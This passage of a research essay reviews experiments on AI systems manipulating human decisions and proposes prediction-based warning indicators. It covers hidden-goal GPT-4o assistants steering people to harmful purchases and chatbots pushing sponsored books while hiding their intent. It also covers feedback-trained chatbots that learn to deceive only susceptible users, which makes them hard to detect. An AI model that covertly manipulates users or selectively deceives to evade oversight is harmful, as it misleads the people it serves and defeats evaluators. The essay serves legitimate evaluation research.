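Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only five of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action, whether or not it involved money. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another, and that developers should test a model where they plan to release it.

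This is sensible advice, but the comparisons support it less than they appear to. They combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in the three countries responded differently to the task as a whole. That might be true even if the AI's advantage over the cards were the same everywhere. The policies, some of the funds and the sums of money also differed between countries. A more direct test would compare the AI's advantage over the cards in each country.

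### Assistants with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. The researchers gave each situation one good option and three harmful ones, whereas neither fund in the DeepMind study was clearly the wrong choice. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees.

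Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of getting the person to choose a particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for succeeding. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option |
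|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the effect size it reports matches the figures in the table.)

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shifts, much as the manipulative instructions made none in DeepMind's policy task. In both studies, giving the AI a hidden goal was enough to influence people. With the neutral assistant, people still moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial cases, so the manipulation accounts for about 33 of the 61 percentage points. People switched to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases with the neutral assistant, compared with 5.3% with the assistant that had only a hidden goal.

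Most people described the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. The list seems to have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

All three assistants had access to the participant's personality scores, so the trial cannot show whether personalisation helped.

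### Mild stakes and invented products

Researchers can't ethically let an AI seriously harm people to test whether it would. In Sabour and colleagues' study, participants chose for an imaginary customer, so a bad choice did not affect them. They also knew nothing about the unbranded products beyond a short description. A real buyer might recognise a brand or read independent reviews, and either would make the buyer harder to mislead.

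DeepMind's participants believed they were risking part of their bonus, but the amounts were small and the bet was not obviously bad. According to the finance task's instructions, the extra dollar could double, stay the same or fall by half, so the possible gain was twice the possible loss. An AI that persuaded more people to take this bet influenced them, but may well have left them better off. People also staked the dollar on their own final plan, so part of the effect may have been greater confidence in whatever they had chosen.

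Influence persists when the product is real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a Kindle catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a title to receive.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored title |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% |
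| Chatbot that listed sponsored titles first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% |

People chose sponsored options about as often with a chatbot as with a search engine, unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the persuasive chatbot's influence. When the chatbot hid its intent, it was less effective, but people still chose sponsored options far more often than they did with the search engine, and fewer than 15% of them noticed any bias.

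Even this experiment provides little evidence of harm. When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, so those titles were no worse on average than the others. A real seller would have reason to promote whatever earned it the most, including books few people would otherwise want.

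Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. Someone choosing a pension has more reason to check the AI's claims than someone choosing a free book. But a real manipulator could spend weeks gaining a person's trust, and could target people in distress, whom Sabour and colleagues excluded for ethical reasons. An experiment could come closer to measuring real harm, while causing little of it, by offering two identical real products at slightly different prices. If an AI persuaded people to buy the more expensive one, the researchers would know exactly how much each person had lost and could refund it.

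## Predictive accuracy as a warning sign of manipulation capability

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive. Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people to evaluate one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and a developer could hardly do that for every update. Scoring a model's predictions of choices that people have already made costs far less. If models that predict people well also tend to manipulate them well, developers could use such a score to decide when to run a full trial.

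### What companies measure now

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that would reasonably add to expected harm "at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't put a number on "substantially". It sets lower warning levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation. The trials by Akbulut and colleagues expand on the manipulation results the company published with Gemini 3 Pro.

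OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The company considered persuasion a society-wide problem that did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release.

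Manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still developing a way to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

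The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Manipulation falls under a separate compliance framework with two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a whole deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

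Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the test. The model runs a campaign over several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms, which ban some of its accounts and limit how fast it can post. It tries to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training because the fully trained models refused both tasks. That version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

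These scores fell in the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The model was close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. The test also used Claude to simulate the users being targeted. Each simulated user is in effect a prediction of how a person would react, so the test's validity depends on the accuracy of those predictions, which Anthropic's account of the test does not include.

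None of the three companies' published sections on manipulation includes a test of how well a model predicts people. The existing thresholds are also hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate, because the companies often used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

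### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative practices outright. The ban covers subliminal or deceptive techniques only if they lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The first condition describes a treatment effect. To prove it statistically, a regulator would need to know what similar people do without the system, and a model's accuracy at predicting ordinary choices would not provide that information.

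The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The website EU Artificial Intelligence Act describes the code's safety chapter as one way for developers of these models to comply with the Act, though under the code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. According to Future of Life Institute's summaries, signatories must also follow a structured process to find other risks (*Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025), then base release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable (*Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025).

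Akbulut and colleagues read both the code and the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Under either definition, a high prediction score would be at most indirect evidence of manipulation.

### Why test prediction at all?

The main advantages of a prediction test are practical. Psych-201 alone contains almost 26 million recorded responses, and a developer can score a model on them without recruiting participants or exposing anyone to manipulation. The developer can also run the same test on every version of a model. Google DeepMind already allows lighter checks, including automated benchmarks, when it updates a previously assessed model, and a prediction test could be one of them. The test would also work on models that refuse to run influence campaigns, since they are unlikely to refuse to predict a choice between two gambles.

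Prediction can also contribute directly to influence. In the most relevant case, a system by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues forecast how far each candidate reply would change a person's mind, then sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made two open models noticeably more persuasive. A developer who knew a model could make such forecasts accurately would have a reason to investigate whether it could manipulate people.

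But many accurate predictors pose no threat. BEAST-GB captured 96% of the predictable variation in choices between gambles, but it can only turn a description of a gamble into a number. A model can also score well by learning that people tend to repeat their earlier choices. And influence doesn't always require a forecasting model. The winning static schedule in the Choice Engineering Competition relied on a forecasting model called CATIE, but RaCaS also steered people well without one, by reacting to each person's choices.

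Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that counting a model's manipulative tactics might indicate before release, without human trials, how much influence it would have, but the counts did not consistently predict success. Prediction scores would also need to be checked against the results of human trials before they could stand in for them.

### Predictable choices can be hard to move

A simple model shows why high accuracy could even be a sign that people are hard to influence. Suppose the probability that someone picks a target option is

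p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηD))

where D is how much more the target is worth to them than the alternative, and η is how consistently they choose the better option. If a message adds a small amount d to the target's value, calculus gives the change in p as approximately

η × p(1 − p) × d

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the person is undecided. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so the same small push changes p about five times as much for the undecided person. The table shows a push of 0.4 for someone with an η of 1.

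| Chance of picking the target | Best possible accuracy | p(1 − p) | Chance after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 59.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 85.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 96.6% |

p(1 − p) is also the variance of a yes-or-no choice, which is the squared error that remains even if a forecaster knows p exactly. In this model, a small push therefore has the most effect on the choices that are hardest to predict. A developer who compared raw accuracy across tasks and treated high accuracy as the warning sign could flag the tasks where people are hardest to influence.

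A strong push can noticeably shift even a predictable choice. When the safe option in the Israeli students' gamble rose from 7 to 30 shekels, the share taking the gamble fell from 71% to 23%, a change of about 2.1 on the log-odds scale. A push of that size would lower a 95% chance of choosing an option to 70%.

The calculation applies to individuals, so a small push will achieve little in an evenly split group if half the people have a 95% chance of choosing the target option and the other half have a 5% chance. If a group includes both decided and undecided people, a seller who could predict individual choices could skip the decided people and concentrate on the undecided ones.

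### Are undecided people easier to influence?

The study of fixed points by George and colleagues seems to contradict this. The 36% of people who resisted the adversary were those who started out close to indifferent.

One explanation is the scale of measurement. George and colleagues appear to have measured susceptibility in log-odds, and p(1 − p) matters only when log-odds are converted into probabilities. If one person moves from −3 to −1 in log-odds and another from 0 to 1, the first moves twice as far. In probability, they move about the same distance, the first from 5% to 27% and the second from 50% to 73%.

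People may also look indifferent for different reasons. Someone who finds two options equally attractive will be swayed by a small advantage. But someone who is clicking without paying attention has an η close to zero, so p stays near 0.5 whatever the options are worth, and a push has almost no effect. The best-fitting model treated more than a quarter of the online workers who chose between gambles as guessing, so it would not be surprising to find a group of people who seem indifferent but are hard to sway.

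An experimenter could distinguish people who are weighing the options from people who are guessing by making one option plainly better for a few rounds. Only those weighing the options would switch to it. Until someone runs this test on the same people before and during steering, neither the formula nor the fixed points can reliably identify who is vulnerable.

### Learning to influence without forecasting

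A system can also learn to influence people directly from their reactions. Imagine a chatbot that has two ways of answering a question, one frank and one flattering. Users approve of 60% of the frank answers and 70% of the flattering ones. The chatbot starts by using each half of the time, so its average approval is 65%. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each answer changes the chatbot's settings θ by

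learning rate × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability of giving that answer, and the last term is the direction in which to change θ to make the answer more likely. Flattering answers earn 0.05 more than the average and frank ones 0.05 less, so training gradually shifts the chatbot towards flattery. The chatbot never has to estimate the 60% or the 70%, and might do it badly if asked.

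Dezfouli and colleagues had to train their adversary on a simulated participant, but a service with millions of users could collect enough real reactions through normal use.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to win approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study is better evidence of what such training teaches a model than of how real people would respond.

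Manipulation that targets a small share of users would be easy to miss. If a chatbot raised the share choosing a harmful option by 50 percentage points among 2% of users, the overall share would rise by one point. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would probably not detect that increase, because its standard error is about two points.

Training on people's reactions could also make a chatbot more influential while lowering its prediction score. Binz and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models worse at imitating people because it is designed to increase user engagement instead.

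This partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring models after release, since some of these effects may only develop in use. But monitoring for fake accounts or banned content can't show what users would have done without the chatbot. To find that out, a company would have to give randomly chosen users an earlier or more neutral version and compare their choices with other users' choices.

### What a useful indicator would report

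A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor warning sign, but a small set of measurements might work. The following set is an inference from the experiments on prediction and steering, and no trial has validated it.

- **Accuracy relative to the noise ceiling.** This removes the advantage of easy tasks, where nearly everyone does the same thing. The choices should be new and unpublished, so that the model can't have seen them in training.
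- **Accuracy on unseen interventions.** The model forecasts how much a message or a change of presentation will alter people's choices, for kinds of intervention that it was not trained on. Researchers compare its error with that of predicting no effect.
- **The gain from individual data.** The model chooses a message for each person, once with the person's past choices and once without, and researchers measure how much more effective the first set of messages is.
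- **Steering of real people under a fixed budget.** The limits on messages, time and rewards are the same for the model and for a human competitor, so neither can win by offering people more.
- **Results for several versions.** Assistants tend to understate what the underlying model can predict. Researchers should therefore also test the base model and a version fine-tuned on human choices, as well as any version trained on users' reactions.

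Only the steering test involves influencing people on purpose. The second and third tests also require experiments, but these can use harmless messages, and researchers can reuse the second test's results for later models.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank wants to test a chatbot that helps people choose a savings account. The researchers offer two accounts with identical terms and different names, so nobody loses by choosing either. A coin toss decides which account is the target for each person. The chatbot can send three messages of up to 50 words. 50% of people choose the target without messages, and 56% do with messages written by a human copywriter.

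The assistant writes all the messages. To test the other two versions, the researchers have the assistant write a dozen candidate messages each time, and the version being tested picks the one with the largest predicted effect. The results below are invented.

| Measurement | Released assistant | Base model | Fine-tuned on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness on ordinary choices | 70% | 80% | 90% |
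| Reduction in error on unseen messages | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Gain from individual data | 0 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Share of people choosing the target | 57% | 58% | 64% |

The second row shows how much each version reduces mean squared error compared with a forecast of no effect. If that forecast's error is 0.0025 and the fine-tuned version's is 0.0015, the reduction is 40%.

With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two shares is about three percentage points. The results therefore don't show that the released assistant is any better than the copywriter, and a company that tested only the assistant might stop testing. The fine-tuned version beats the copywriter by eight points. It can predict the effects of new messages, and five points of its effect come from using information about the individual. These results should raise concern, especially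 if outsiders can fine-tune the model or if the bank keeps records of its customers' choices.

If only completeness had risen, from 70% to 90%, there would be little reason to worry, because the model would have become better at predicting what people do when left alone. A rise in the second or third row would be a good reason to run the steering test again. An increase in steering itself should raise concern even if the other rows stayed the same, because the model would have found a way to influence people that the prediction tests had missed.

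Concern should fall if several versions of the model, including the fine-tuned one, fail to beat the copywriter in large trials with different kinds of choices. A low prediction score alone should not lower concern, because ordinary post-training can reduce that score without making a model any less persuasive. A company could therefore make a model look safer by accident.

Two identical accounts are also the easiest case, because people have no reason to prefer either. Moving the share from 50% to 64% raises the log-odds by 0.58. The same push toward a bad account that only 10% of people would normally choose would raise its share to 16.5%. That is a rise of 6.5 percentage points rather than 14, but among a million customers it would still mean 65,000 more people with a bad account. The researchers should therefore include some choices where one option is clearly better, perhaps because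 of a small price difference that they refund afterwards, and shouldn't assume that the push will be equally strong there.

Even then, the steering test would measure all persuasion, including good arguments. Independent raters could check the messages for false claims and pressure. The researchers could also repeat the test with a version of the model restricted to accurate and relevant statements. If that version steered people just as well, the model's influence would not depend on deception, though it would still be covert if the target were hidden.

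To find out whether prediction tests can replace a direct test of steering, researchers would have to run all of them on many models. Only a few comparisons exist so far, such as those between CATIE and Q-learning and between the two attackers in the trivia game. With 20 models, a correlation between prediction and steering would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Newer models may be better at both, so researchers would also need to check whether adding prediction scores to a test of general ability improves estimates of steering.
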